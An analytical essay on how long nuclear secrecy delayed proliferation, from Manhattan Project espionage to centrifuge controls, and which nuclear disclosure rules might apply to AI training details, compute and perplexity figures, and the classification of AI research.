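Nuclear secrecy meant that citizens knew less about what their own government was doing, and the benefit they could expect in return was a slower spread of the bomb to other countries. American secrecy clearly failed to protect the design, since the Soviet Union tested a copy of the Nagasaki bomb in August 1949. Historians have since tried to estimate how much time the Soviet Union saved through spying. Their estimates also set an upper limit on how long better wartime security could have delayed the Soviet bomb, because even perfect security would only have stopped the spies.

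### Ten thousand pages

Two physicists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, separately gave Moscow the bomb's design. Fuchs was a German communist who had taken refuge in Britain, and Hall was an American who was 19 when he offered his help in 1944. Having two sources eased the Soviet fear of disinformation, which was serious because the leaders of the Soviet bomb project had reason to think they would be executed if the first test failed. Other spies supplied plans of the Oak Ridge plant, data on a Canadian reactor and a tiny sample of uranium-235. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of the Manhattan Project's spies, estimates that they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material in total. Soviet agents made up less than 0.1 percent of the Manhattan Project's employees.

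Groves later told Congress that the project's security officers had mainly tried to prevent leaks and indiscretions, not to find disloyal employees. Their system worked well against American politicians such as Representative Engel, but much less well against committed spies with authorized access.

David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, so spying saved two or three years. Michael Gordin is not sure it saved any, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously that they may have gained only confidence. The espionage study replies that checking a design is normally easier than inventing one, which seems right, but the study also calls Holloway's figure a subjective guess.

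A stolen design can save less time than its inventors spent on it. Suppose a country needs *M* years to produce its fissile material and *D* years to design the bomb, and works on both at once. It can test its first bomb after

max(*M*, *D*)

years. If the material takes four years and the design three, stealing the design saves nothing. Stealing advice on how to make the material could save a good deal.

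Stolen papers could guide the Soviet bomb project, but its biggest obstacle was obtaining material. Soviet physicists were already strong. According to Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, they had built Europe's first cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, and held international conferences on nuclear physics during the 1930s. But the bomb project had very few people and little money until August 1945. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a committee under Beria that could give orders to any ministry. It had to find uranium at home and in Eastern Europe, create an industry to process it and build the plants. Beria used prisoners for much of the construction and the most dangerous jobs. The project also needed very pure graphite, which German industry had failed to provide during the war.

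Spying indirectly helped the Soviet Union with its uranium shortage. The Western Allies had tried to corner the world's supply of high-quality ore. The ore left to the Soviet Union was good enough for making plutonium, but separating enough uranium-235 from it would have been slower and more expensive. A plutonium bomb was harder to design, but Fuchs and Hall had supplied the design. The stolen design therefore made the Allies' control of high-quality ore less effective. This is probably the best reason to think that spying saved the Soviet Union at least a year.

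Even a short delay might have mattered. Stalin had earlier refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South. The espionage study argues that he agreed in 1950 partly because he expected Soviet nuclear weapons to keep the Americans out.

### Three physicists at Livermore

By the 1960s American officials also worried about the next country to want a bomb, which they called the Nth country. In the spring of 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two young physicists who had never worked on weapons, to design a bomb from published sources. Robert Selden joined them a year later, and Pipkorn eventually left for another job at the laboratory.

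The National Security Archive (2025) describes the rules of the Nth Country Experiment. The physicists had to avoid all secret information. They could communicate with the committee that supervised them only in writing, so that no expert could give away an answer through a facial expression. They could use Livermore's computers. Everything they wrote about the design was classified from the moment they wrote it. Their goal was to design a "militarily significant" weapon that would give a small nation more influence abroad.

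They finished after about three person-years of work. In April 1967 the laboratory held a "hypothetical test" of the design. James Frank, a senior weapons designer, later told them that their bomb would have produced an explosion of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, thinks that people cite this result too confidently. Government reviewers have blacked out nearly all of the technical evaluation. In the fragments that remain, two Livermore experts wrote that the young physicists' numbers disagreed with the laboratory's own calculations, and that the physicists' confidence in the size of the explosion was unwarranted. Wellerstein suspects the explosion would have been a few kilotons at most. When he wrote, the best evidence of success was Dobson's memory of a conversation. The documents published in 2025 are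 somewhat stronger evidence because they show Frank telling official audiences that the experiment had succeeded. But without the missing pages, outsiders can't tell what Frank counted as success.

The experiment did not test whether the designers could obtain plutonium or build anything. The laboratory's report called plutonium the major expense, because producing it would take facilities costing about $60 million and several hundred people to run them. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have done as well, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They had twenty years of open literature to read, and they knew a bomb was possible.

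If the design was as good as Frank said, then by 1967 keeping it secret added about three person-years of work for a country trying to build a bomb. A government that could afford the plutonium could surely have paid physicists to do that work. The rules for the Smyth Report had allowed officials to publish facts that would take up to 15 person-years to find.

### Skills that documents leave out

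A country with a bomb design on paper may still be a long way from having a bomb. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that building one depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people gain through practice rather than from written instructions. If countries stopped designing weapons and the experienced designers died without training anyone, much of this skill would be lost, and later designers would partly have to reinvent the bomb.

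The Manhattan Project's physicists underestimated the engineering problems of building the bomb. In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi write that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on these problems.

Dennis gives more examples in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. The Soviet Union had Fuchs's documents but still took four years to produce a bomb, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. Livermore's scientists had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed, and one left the tower that held the device standing. In 1982, if news reports are correct, China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons. Dennis thinks this hardly sped up the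 Pakistani program.

These cases are suggestive, but other explanations fit them too. Livermore was trying new designs that might have failed no matter who built them. Britain fits the argument poorly, because it tested its first bomb in 1952, three years after the Soviet Union, even though several British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and Fuchs himself worked in Britain after the war. Money and priority seem to have mattered more than skill.

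Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a program slower, more expensive and more likely to fail at first, but does not stop it. He also points out that such skill becomes easier to obtain. Copying DNA once took a technician with "golden hands," but laboratories can now buy a machine to do it. As manufacturers build more skill into ordinary equipment, this protection weakens for everyone, regardless of what governments classify.

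### Closing an open field

The gas centrifuge, which had prompted the AEC to draft its permit rule for private researchers, spins uranium in gas form at high speed. The Manhattan Project tried centrifuges but gave up because they kept breaking down. After the war, German and Austrian scientists held in the Soviet Union solved many of the problems. One of the scientists, Gernot Zippe, went home in 1956 and talked freely about his work. A two-hour conversation with him in Amsterdam led the Dutch team to change its centrifuge design within days. He then worked on an unclassified project at the University of Virginia.

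By early 1960 American officials were alarmed about the gas centrifuge. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) describes a contractor's study for the AEC which found that a small, hidden centrifuge plant would not be too difficult to build. The study estimated that an advanced industrial country would need about five years to produce material for weapons, and that a country with little industry would need about eight, with outside help. In July the United States asked West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain to keep their centrifuge research secret.

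Officials and scientists raised most of the objections to secrecy at once. The British, who already classified their work, thought enough had been published for someone to build an inefficient but usable plant. The Germans had promised not to make nuclear weapons and feared that secret research would look like a weapons program. Wilhelm Groth, who led their centrifuge work and had written to the German War Office about explosives in 1939, said it was a "bit late" for secrecy. AEC chairman John McCone admitted that controlling the secret might be almost impossible but thought it was "worth trying." The most useful argument for secrecy came from Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch work and said the published papers left out the practical know-how.

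Someone leaked the talks about the secrecy request to a trade publication, and in October front-page stories in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* made the centrifuge famous. West Germany still classified its new research, and the Netherlands did the same in early 1961.

The arrangement's one real strength was that few people knew the secrets. By the end of 1966, no more than about 600 Americans had held clearances for centrifuge work, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion and around half a million for nuclear weapons. But the AEC conceded in a review at about that time that a country might still make significant progress using unclassified information.

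In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked in the Netherlands, took centrifuge designs home. He also needed foreign parts and equipment, which his network secretly bought. From the 1980s the network supplied Iran, and the technology later reached Libya and North Korea. Historians disagree about whether Khan gave Iran much of a head start.

The agreement had lasted about 15 years when Khan defeated it, but centrifuge secrecy probably delayed Pakistan by three or four years at most, because Pakistan did not decide to seek a bomb until 1972.

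### Twenty countries and nine arsenals

Most countries that developed centrifuges did not need stolen technology. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) studied about twenty national programs and concluded that nearly any state could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or restricted materials. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries had succeeded with resources that many or most developing countries could match today.

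Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who once advised the State Department, told MIT News' *3 Questions* that technology was a barrier to building nuclear weapons at first but stopped being one during the 1970s and 1980s. Most countries that could build them, including Italy and Sweden, never did. He attributes this to their security, their economic ties and the disapproval they would face. He wants governments to address those motives instead of relying on secrecy and export controls.

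In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there could be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and today there are nine. Lack of ability can't explain why so many of the countries that could enrich uranium didn't go on to build weapons.

However, political choice and technical difficulty are hard to separate. A leader who expects a bomb to take ten years is more likely to accept an ally's protection than one who expects it to take two. Countries that looked at the cost and never started do not appear in a history of centrifuge programs, so Kemp's evidence can't show how many of them secrecy discouraged. The former British diplomat Peter Jenkins, in LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, takes from Kemp the moderate lesson that policy should depend less on restricting supply and more on influencing motives, which seems about right.

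Kemp is also closer to MacKenzie and Spinardi than he first appears. The barrier he still takes seriously is a state's ability to run a research program, and he names Libya and possibly Iraq as states that could not do it well. That ability is also a skill learned by practice, and a competent organization can develop the other skills it lacks. A badly run organization may be unable to use even the equipment it buys.

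### One year or five

In 1970 a Pentagon advisory panel guessed that tightly controlled information would stay secret for perhaps five years on average (Defense Science Board, 1970). For anything vital, it advised against relying on secrecy for more than one year. The physicist Frederick Seitz chaired the panel, and its members included Edward Teller, who supported weapons research.

These figures are compatible. If a secret lasts five years on average and is equally likely to get out at any time, the chance that it has gotten out after *t* years is

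1 − e^(−*t*/5)

That comes to 18 percent after one year and 63 percent after five. Many secrets would last much longer, but a planner who needed to be fairly sure a secret would hold could count on it for only about a year.

The task force gave no data for its guess, which was about military technology in general. Its nuclear example was the hydrogen bomb, which Britain and China developed without long delays despite elaborate American and Soviet secrecy. China tested one in 1967, less than three years after its first atomic bomb but almost 15 years after the first American hydrogen bomb test. China probably spent most of that gap building an industry, which it would have had to do even without secrecy.

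The task force thought that secrecy was most useful close to production, for detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques. It also wanted to keep weaknesses in working systems secret until they were fixed. It thought nearly all research and much early development should be open, because secrecy slowed American scientists too. The American lead in computers and microwave electronics had grown after the government released wartime research in 1946. The task force suggested cutting classified technical information by as much as 90 percent. It also suspected that secrecy sometimes kept information from friends more effectively than from enemies. The 1946 Act had cut Britain off from research it had helped to start.

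### Counting the material

Governments can also try to control fissile material, the most difficult part of a bomb to produce according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). In 1946 the United States proposed that an international agency run uranium mining and the separation of fissile material everywhere. According to Brown's history of these early plans, it offered to scrap its own bombs once the agency was working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Under the Nonproliferation Treaty of 1970, countries without nuclear weapons accept a more modest system called safeguards. They declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check the accounts.

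Material is easier to guard than information, which can be copied without anything going missing. Fuchs passed secrets to the Soviet Union while the documents stayed in their files, and British and American intelligence identified him only in 1949, after decoding Soviet cables. Missing plutonium shows up in inventory records if the amount is larger than the measurement error. Controlling material also works against a country that already knows how to build a bomb.

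Control over nuclear materials fails when sellers are careless. In 1959 Norway supplied Israel with twenty tons of heavy water on terms that did not let Norwegian inspectors check it inside the reactor. Israel used it in the reactor that supported its weapons program.

Inspectors also need to know where to look. A 1961 Oak Ridge study, which Burr published, rated the chances of finding a deliberately hidden centrifuge plant as "very poor." A state with such a plant could give inspectors perfect accounts of all its nuclear material except the uranium it enriched there. Secrecy about centrifuges was therefore more useful than secrecy about bomb design, because it helped protect the safeguards.

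### How much time each secret bought

The estimates below are rough, and each applies only to a country that was actually trying to build a bomb.

| Withheld fact | How others learned it | Time it probably bought |
|---|---|---|
| That a bomb was possible | Hiroshima | None after August 1945 |
| Which ways of making the material worked | Spies and the Smyth Report | Little against the Soviet Union, perhaps a year or more against a country without spies |
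| Basic bomb design | Spies, and later open literature | At most two or three years in the 1940s, and less by 1967 |
| Centrifuge know-how | National research programs and Khan's theft | Three or four years against Pakistan, little against industrial countries |
| Skill in making and assembling parts | Practice | Possibly several years, mostly without any help from secrecy |

All of these delays were much shorter than the 15 to 20 years that Groves had predicted for a country working in secret. They were still useful if governments used the time. The centrifuge agreement held while diplomats negotiated the Nonproliferation Treaty, which gave many countries a reason not to use the technology they would soon be able to build.

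## Which nuclear disclosure practices could be applied to AI training?

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld an AI model, GPT-2, to gain time, much as Szilard had tried to do with physics papers. GPT-2 could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs, and the company worried that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. OpenAI published a paper describing the model's design and size (1.5 billion parameters), but it released only a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training code and the data.

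OpenAI called this a staged release. It put out larger versions in May and August, while outside researchers studied how people might misuse them. When it released the full model on November 5, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

By that time other people had copied the model. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had rebuilt GPT-2 and would release his version. He changed his mind after other researchers, including some at OpenAI, argued with him. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two researchers from Brown University, released a model of the same size, which they had trained with about $50,000 of computing. The staged release had therefore delayed people with no inside knowledge by about six months. Leahy's restraint made little difference, because somebody else was willing to publish.

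Szilard wanted to hide measurements, whereas OpenAI explained how it made GPT-2 and withheld the model itself. That approach would work well for a bomb, because building one requires a plutonium plant, but building GPT-2 required only $50,000. The delay was still of some use, because researchers spent it testing software that detects machine-written text. Nothing terrible followed the full release, so this model probably didn't need the caution, though OpenAI could not have known that in February. OpenAI continued to withhold later models, offering GPT-3 only through a paid service in 2020, and by 2023 it was withholding the method too.

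### The cryptography findings of 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

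These are discoveries researchers made with AI models, not facts about the models' training. But they put AI developers in a position close to that of Szilard, who also had a scientific result that an enemy could use.

In early December the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not mention this request in their statement or announce a pause. They cited an essay against slowing down by Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner.

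Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, agreed that companies should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use. She objected to slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a stake in public confidence in cryptography, though her argument doesn't depend on that stake.

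Breit's committee made the same distinction in 1940. It stopped publication but not experiments, and Fermi went on measuring. The NSA's reported request for a pause therefore went further than the first American censors of fission research did. It also has a drawback they avoided, because American researchers who stop looking for weaknesses won't find out which systems to replace. The best argument for a pause is that a spy can steal any new finding, as Fuchs did at Los Alamos.

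Conditions for secrecy were better in 2026 than in 1939. Szilard needed about six groups in four countries to keep silent, and none of them could check on the others. In 2026 two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, held the findings, and one government could talk to both. But they had made their discoveries independently within a few months of each other, which suggests that a third laboratory with a similar model could do the same. Both companies pointed out that there are also labs outside the United States.

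Georgy Flerov had to infer from missing papers that Americans were hiding something, whereas in 2026 the American government announced that it was. The announcement told foreign codebreakers that there was a problem to find, and that the newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist quantum computers, did not share it. The government had a good reason to reveal this much, because banks and hospitals won't replace working systems unless someone tells them to. There was no such reason to disclose Fermi's carbon figure, because nobody needed it for defense.

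The secret also has a natural end date. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. The Pentagon panel of 1970 guessed that closely held information stays secret for about five years on average. If that is right, the chance of a leak within seven months is

1 − e^(−0.58/5) ≈ 11 percent

If rival laboratories need only a year on average to find the same weaknesses, the chance is 44 percent. The deadline covers only two companies, and other organizations may take much longer. Anyone who records encrypted messages now may be able to read them later.

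People outside this small circle couldn't judge how serious the flaws were. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) compares two government notices from December 2. In one, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone wrote of "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information." Both notices could be right if the flaws are serious but hard to exploit today. The companies named no algorithm, so bitcoin owners, for example, couldn't tell whether the flaws affected the signatures that prove ownership.

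Anthropic withheld weaknesses that somebody might soon exploit, but on November 30 it published other AI-assisted results, on the lattice mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards. According to Goldwasser, the attack described in those results would need astronomical quantum computing resources to threaten systems in use. Deciding what to publish by how soon a weakness could be exploited is sensible, and it is close to how Tolman's committee weighed benefit against harm.

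### The Smyth rules applied to a training run

The 1945 rules for the Smyth Report are at least specific enough to try on AI training details, for which developers have published no comparable rule. They set three conditions for disclosing a fact: (I) it mattered to general understanding or to science, (II) competent scientists already knew it or could deduce it, and (III) it either was irrelevant to making bombs or could be discovered by a small college laboratory within a year. The rules can be read as requiring all three conditions, or condition I plus at least one of the others.

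The AI equivalent of "making bombs" is training a model that could help cause mass harm, and the equivalent of the college laboratory is a university's computing cluster. The answers in this table are judgments, and a security officer at a frontier developer would disagree with several of them.

| Training detail | I | II | III | All three required | I plus either | What the answer turns on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
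| Total compute | Yes | Doubtful | No | Out | Disputed | How well outsiders can estimate it |
| Cost | Yes | Yes | Yes | In | In | Whether it gives away the compute |
| Parameter count | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Whether anyone outside the industry needs it |
| Which websites and books went in | Yes | No | Yes | Out | In | Whether any of them teach dangerous skills |
| Custom practice problems | Yes | No | No | Out | Out | Little |
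| A new architecture | Yes | No | Doubtful | Out | Disputed | Whether it works at small scale |
| A reinforcement learning method | Yes | Doubtful | No | Out | Disputed | Whether rivals will guess it |
| Safety test results | Yes | No | Mostly | Out | In | Whether they show attackers a weak point |

If a fact has to meet all three conditions, only the cost clearly passes. Safety test results fail condition II because nobody outside the company could have guessed them, which is also why the public needs them. Oppenheimer's role at Los Alamos failed it for the same reason, and Smyth published it anyway. Anyone who adapts the rules to AI should therefore use the looser reading. Under that reading, developers would release the list of websites and books, which most of them withhold.

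The rules also judge each fact separately, but the cost can give away the compute. Suppose a company reveals that its final training run cost $100 million. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, has a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 30 percent of that in training, then the run used about

($100 million ÷ $2) × 3,600 × 0.3 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations

The prices are only illustrative, but a rival would know the real ones and could use them to estimate a company's compute from its published cost. The table nevertheless includes one of these figures and treats the other as disputed.

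Whether a new architecture passes depends on how much equipment it takes to discover it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an investigation of the innovations behind two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, or roughly 10²¹ operations. Eight such chips can do that in about five days, so a well-equipped university could have found that half.

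A new idea still has to be tested at large scale, though. Practitioners report that many ideas that do well in small experiments disappoint in large ones, and Scher cites research showing that several of the most important innovations bring different gains at different scales. A university could invent such a method but not learn whether it was worth using. A rival would most like to know which ideas worked in the large experiments, just as a government in 1945 wanted to know which ways of making fissile material had worked.

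Condition II has a historical test in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards good answers. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, an early "reasoning" model. OpenAI showed that o1's scores rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think, but it did not explain the training method. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model of similar ability, and described a fairly simple training method. Competent scientists had evidently needed little more than the news that someone had succeeded. By that standard OpenAI could have published its method in September, but it couldn't have been certain then that others would work it out, and the final 1945 wording covered only facts that "will surely be deduced."

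The 15-person limit is also harder to apply now than it was in 1945, when the amount 15 scientists could discover in a year was fairly stable. A university group with AI agents to run its experiments can discover much more in a year, so more information would qualify for release every year without anyone deciding that it should. The lack of a limit on the total released also matters, because a training method consists largely of small improvements that could each qualify separately.

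Anthropic has applied a simpler rule to outside evaluators. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at the company. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This rule resembles condition III without condition I, since it accounts for what a rival would gain from the information but not what the public would miss without it.

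The arrangement is better than Smyth's in one respect, because METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended on it. METR also published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Smyth could not mark his omissions this way. Even so, METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted content.

### Totals without methods

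Warhead counts let voters see how large the American arsenal was but gave other countries almost no help in building one. Some AI companies have begun to publish figures that could likewise inform the public about training while revealing little about how to do it.

The largest disclosed figure is in Anthropic's securities filings from the fall of 2026. *Fortune* reported in November that the company had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion per quarter. Investors can use the figure to judge the financial risk, and citizens can see how big the project is. Competitors learn roughly how much capacity Anthropic expects to have. But nobody can work out the size of a training run from the total, because the company will spend the money over a long period and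 on serving customers as well as training.

Training compute is the closest equivalent to a warhead count. In early December Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that people tended to overestimate it. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports his figures. By his figures, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 43,000 H100 chips for three months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had the equivalent of about 40 times that many H100s at the end of 2025.

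Legislators can use this disclosure to judge compute thresholds such as the 10²⁶ operations in California's SB 53, which many of the year's leading models may have fallen below. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter backslashN (2026) saw a problem for international agreements too. Some proposals would let researchers publish their methods, assuming that governments could monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier training needs less compute than people thought, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that McCandlish's statement covered only most of the models, so the largest could have used more compute.

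The figure was also useful to competitors. Unlike a warhead count, a low compute figure next to a high test score shows that Anthropic's methods are efficient, though not what they are, and that a company with a smaller budget might catch up.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also published scores for how well their models predict text after pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training. If a model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −log *p*. The pretraining loss is the average over a test text of *N* tokens:

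*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *pᵢ*

With natural logarithms, perplexity is *e^L*. A perplexity of 4 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity is better.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's scores on November 22. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, admitted that the scores gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand," but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. He proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

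On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's matching curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to 机器之心, the curve runs from the first Claude model of 2023 to three models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released. The companies' choices were linked, as the physicists' had been in 1939, but here one company's disclosure prompted the other to make one that both wanted.

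Anthropic may have considered the same information too sensitive a month earlier. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin, who strongly suspected, without inside information, that METR's unredacted report contained Anthropic's perplexity scores. If he was right, Anthropic changed its mind more because a competitor chose to publish than because of how dangerous the scores were.

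Outsiders learned a lot from these few numbers. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's scores. They found that the loss (log-perplexity) fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Mowshowitz, an AI commentator, noticed that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. He concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between had come from later stages of training.

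Competitors could also use the scores when deciding where to spend a few billion dollars. Many people had wondered whether pretraining had stopped improving models. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took OpenAI's data as supporting evidence, from inside a closed laboratory, that it had not.

Loss is also a poor guide to what a finished model can do. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, gives some of the figures from Anthropic's comparison of loss with an index of overall capability:

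| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the best loss in the table, but o3 is more capable. The loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used heavily for o1 and o3. A limit based only on loss would let companies keep improving their models through reinforcement learning, and oaoage reports Anthropic's worry that this could be the more dangerous direction.

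In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the size of this loophole. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (plausible range 35 to 75 percent). Ivanov doubts we can assume the same holds for closed models, but if it does, capping perplexity would at best slow progress by about half.

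The scores are also harder to check than warhead counts. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the curves fall but not how low they are. Companies can also change the result by altering the training mix or the test format. OpenAI's test set was small, and according to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve was a measurement artifact. An independent body could remove some of these doubts by running every company's models on the same hidden text, though it would have to correct for differences in how the companies divide text into tokens.

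The Energy Department's plutonium accounts may be a better model than a single total. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company allocates its compute, how well it oversees its AI agents and how much of its research AI performs. By the company's own estimate, Claude led 26 percent of research and development work in August 2026. A full compute account would start with the capacity of a company's chips and subtract what went to customers, experiments, large training runs and idle time. If the company had 100 units of capacity and could explain only 94, an auditor would ask about the other six, just as residents near the plutonium plants could ask about the missing 2.8 tons. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators inside the company monitor measurements like these. Without such a check, the public would have to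 trust the company's figures.

### Classifying AI research

So far, AI companies have mostly decided what to publish about their methods. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine a compulsory alternative based on the Atomic Energy Act. Congress would authorize certain agencies to classify dangerous kinds of AI research, including private research. Researchers who published their findings before the government declassified them would face penalties like those for revealing other classified information.

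They support this partly with the nuclear record. Countries have used nuclear weapons in only two attacks, nine states have them, and no terrorist group is publicly known to have any. They concede that secrecy may have contributed indirectly, but they should probably have conceded more, because fissile material was very hard to make and many states that could have made it chose not to build a bomb.

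The main legal obstacle is the First Amendment. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect research in universities and probably in companies, though perhaps less strongly. Forbidding someone to publish is a prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional. To overcome that presumption, the government would have to show that publication posed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety.

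A description of a better training method would rarely meet that test. A reader would still need chips, data and months of work, and the harm would depend on what they did with the finished model. Judge Warren blocked an article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but his order was preliminary and no appeals court ruled on it. The cryptography findings of 2026 would make a stronger case, because attackers might be able to use a published method against systems already in service. The government got the companies behind those findings to keep their methods secret without going to court.

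In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as an academic project and a paper explaining it. The government treated the program as a weapon that required an export license. A federal district court agreed with him that code could be speech. An appeals court then distinguished object code, the form that instructs a machine, from code that people read. Mark and Scher stress that the case set no binding precedent, but infer that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and not its weights. This would make it harder to classify research, because courts would be most likely to protect the explanations of methods that a government trying to classify research would most want to suppress.

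For that reason, licensing models looks legally safer than classifying ideas. Under what Mark and Scher call approval regulation, a company would have to convince an agency that a model was safe before releasing it, much as drug companies and nuclear plant builders must. They think courts would probably accept this if Congress gave the agency clear authority. They worry more about whether an agency bound by normal rulemaking could keep up with the technology.

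Another proposal is to review papers before publication, which Scher includes in a list of 28 ways to check compliance with an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. Organizations that did permitted but sensitive research would register their plans and submit their papers to inspectors. Breit's committee reviewed papers in much the same way, but in 1940 journal editors cooperated voluntarily and nobody had to register an experiment. Scher's list also includes resident auditors, like the inspectors that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

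Review is easier to defend in an American court if the researcher has agreed to it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court enforced a contract that required a former CIA officer to submit his writing for review. The Atomic Energy Commission had used a contract similarly with KMS Industries. A government could make review a condition of using its supercomputers or receiving its grants, but that would not cover a company with its own data centers.

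A mandatory rule would also be hard to enforce against small groups. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100 chips in the world, yet researchers have made important discoveries with fewer chips. The government could most easily enforce secrecy on universities and open-weight developers, because they still publish their methods. Frontier developers already withhold theirs, and classification would give them a legal reason to refuse to answer questions from legislators or journalists.

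## Where does the analogy fail?

Borrowing nuclear rules for AI training makes sense only if secrecy serves a similar purpose in both fields, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of early plans to put atomic energy under international control, lists eleven ways in which nuclear technology in the 1940s is a poor guide to AI. One is that governments guarded nuclear technology closely, while AI was broadly held and public. That description was fair in 2021 but has become less so since OpenAI stopped disclosing how it trained its models.

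A difference between AI and the bomb matters for disclosure only if it changes how much a published fact would help a rival or the public. Some differences make the case for secrecy stronger for AI than it was for the bomb, and others make it weaker.

### A copy of the finished product

A spy who stole the complete plans of the Hanford plant in 1945 would still have had to build the plant, but a thief who copies an AI model's weights has the model itself and can run it on rented servers. Hatz cites Sastry and colleagues, who noted in a 2024 study of computing hardware that this risk has no direct nuclear parallel.

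This is a strong reason to guard the weights, but a developer can do that and still publish training details such as its compute and data sources. In the language of the 1995 National Research Council committee, the weights of a dangerous model belong inside a high fence, but that doesn't determine what else belongs there.

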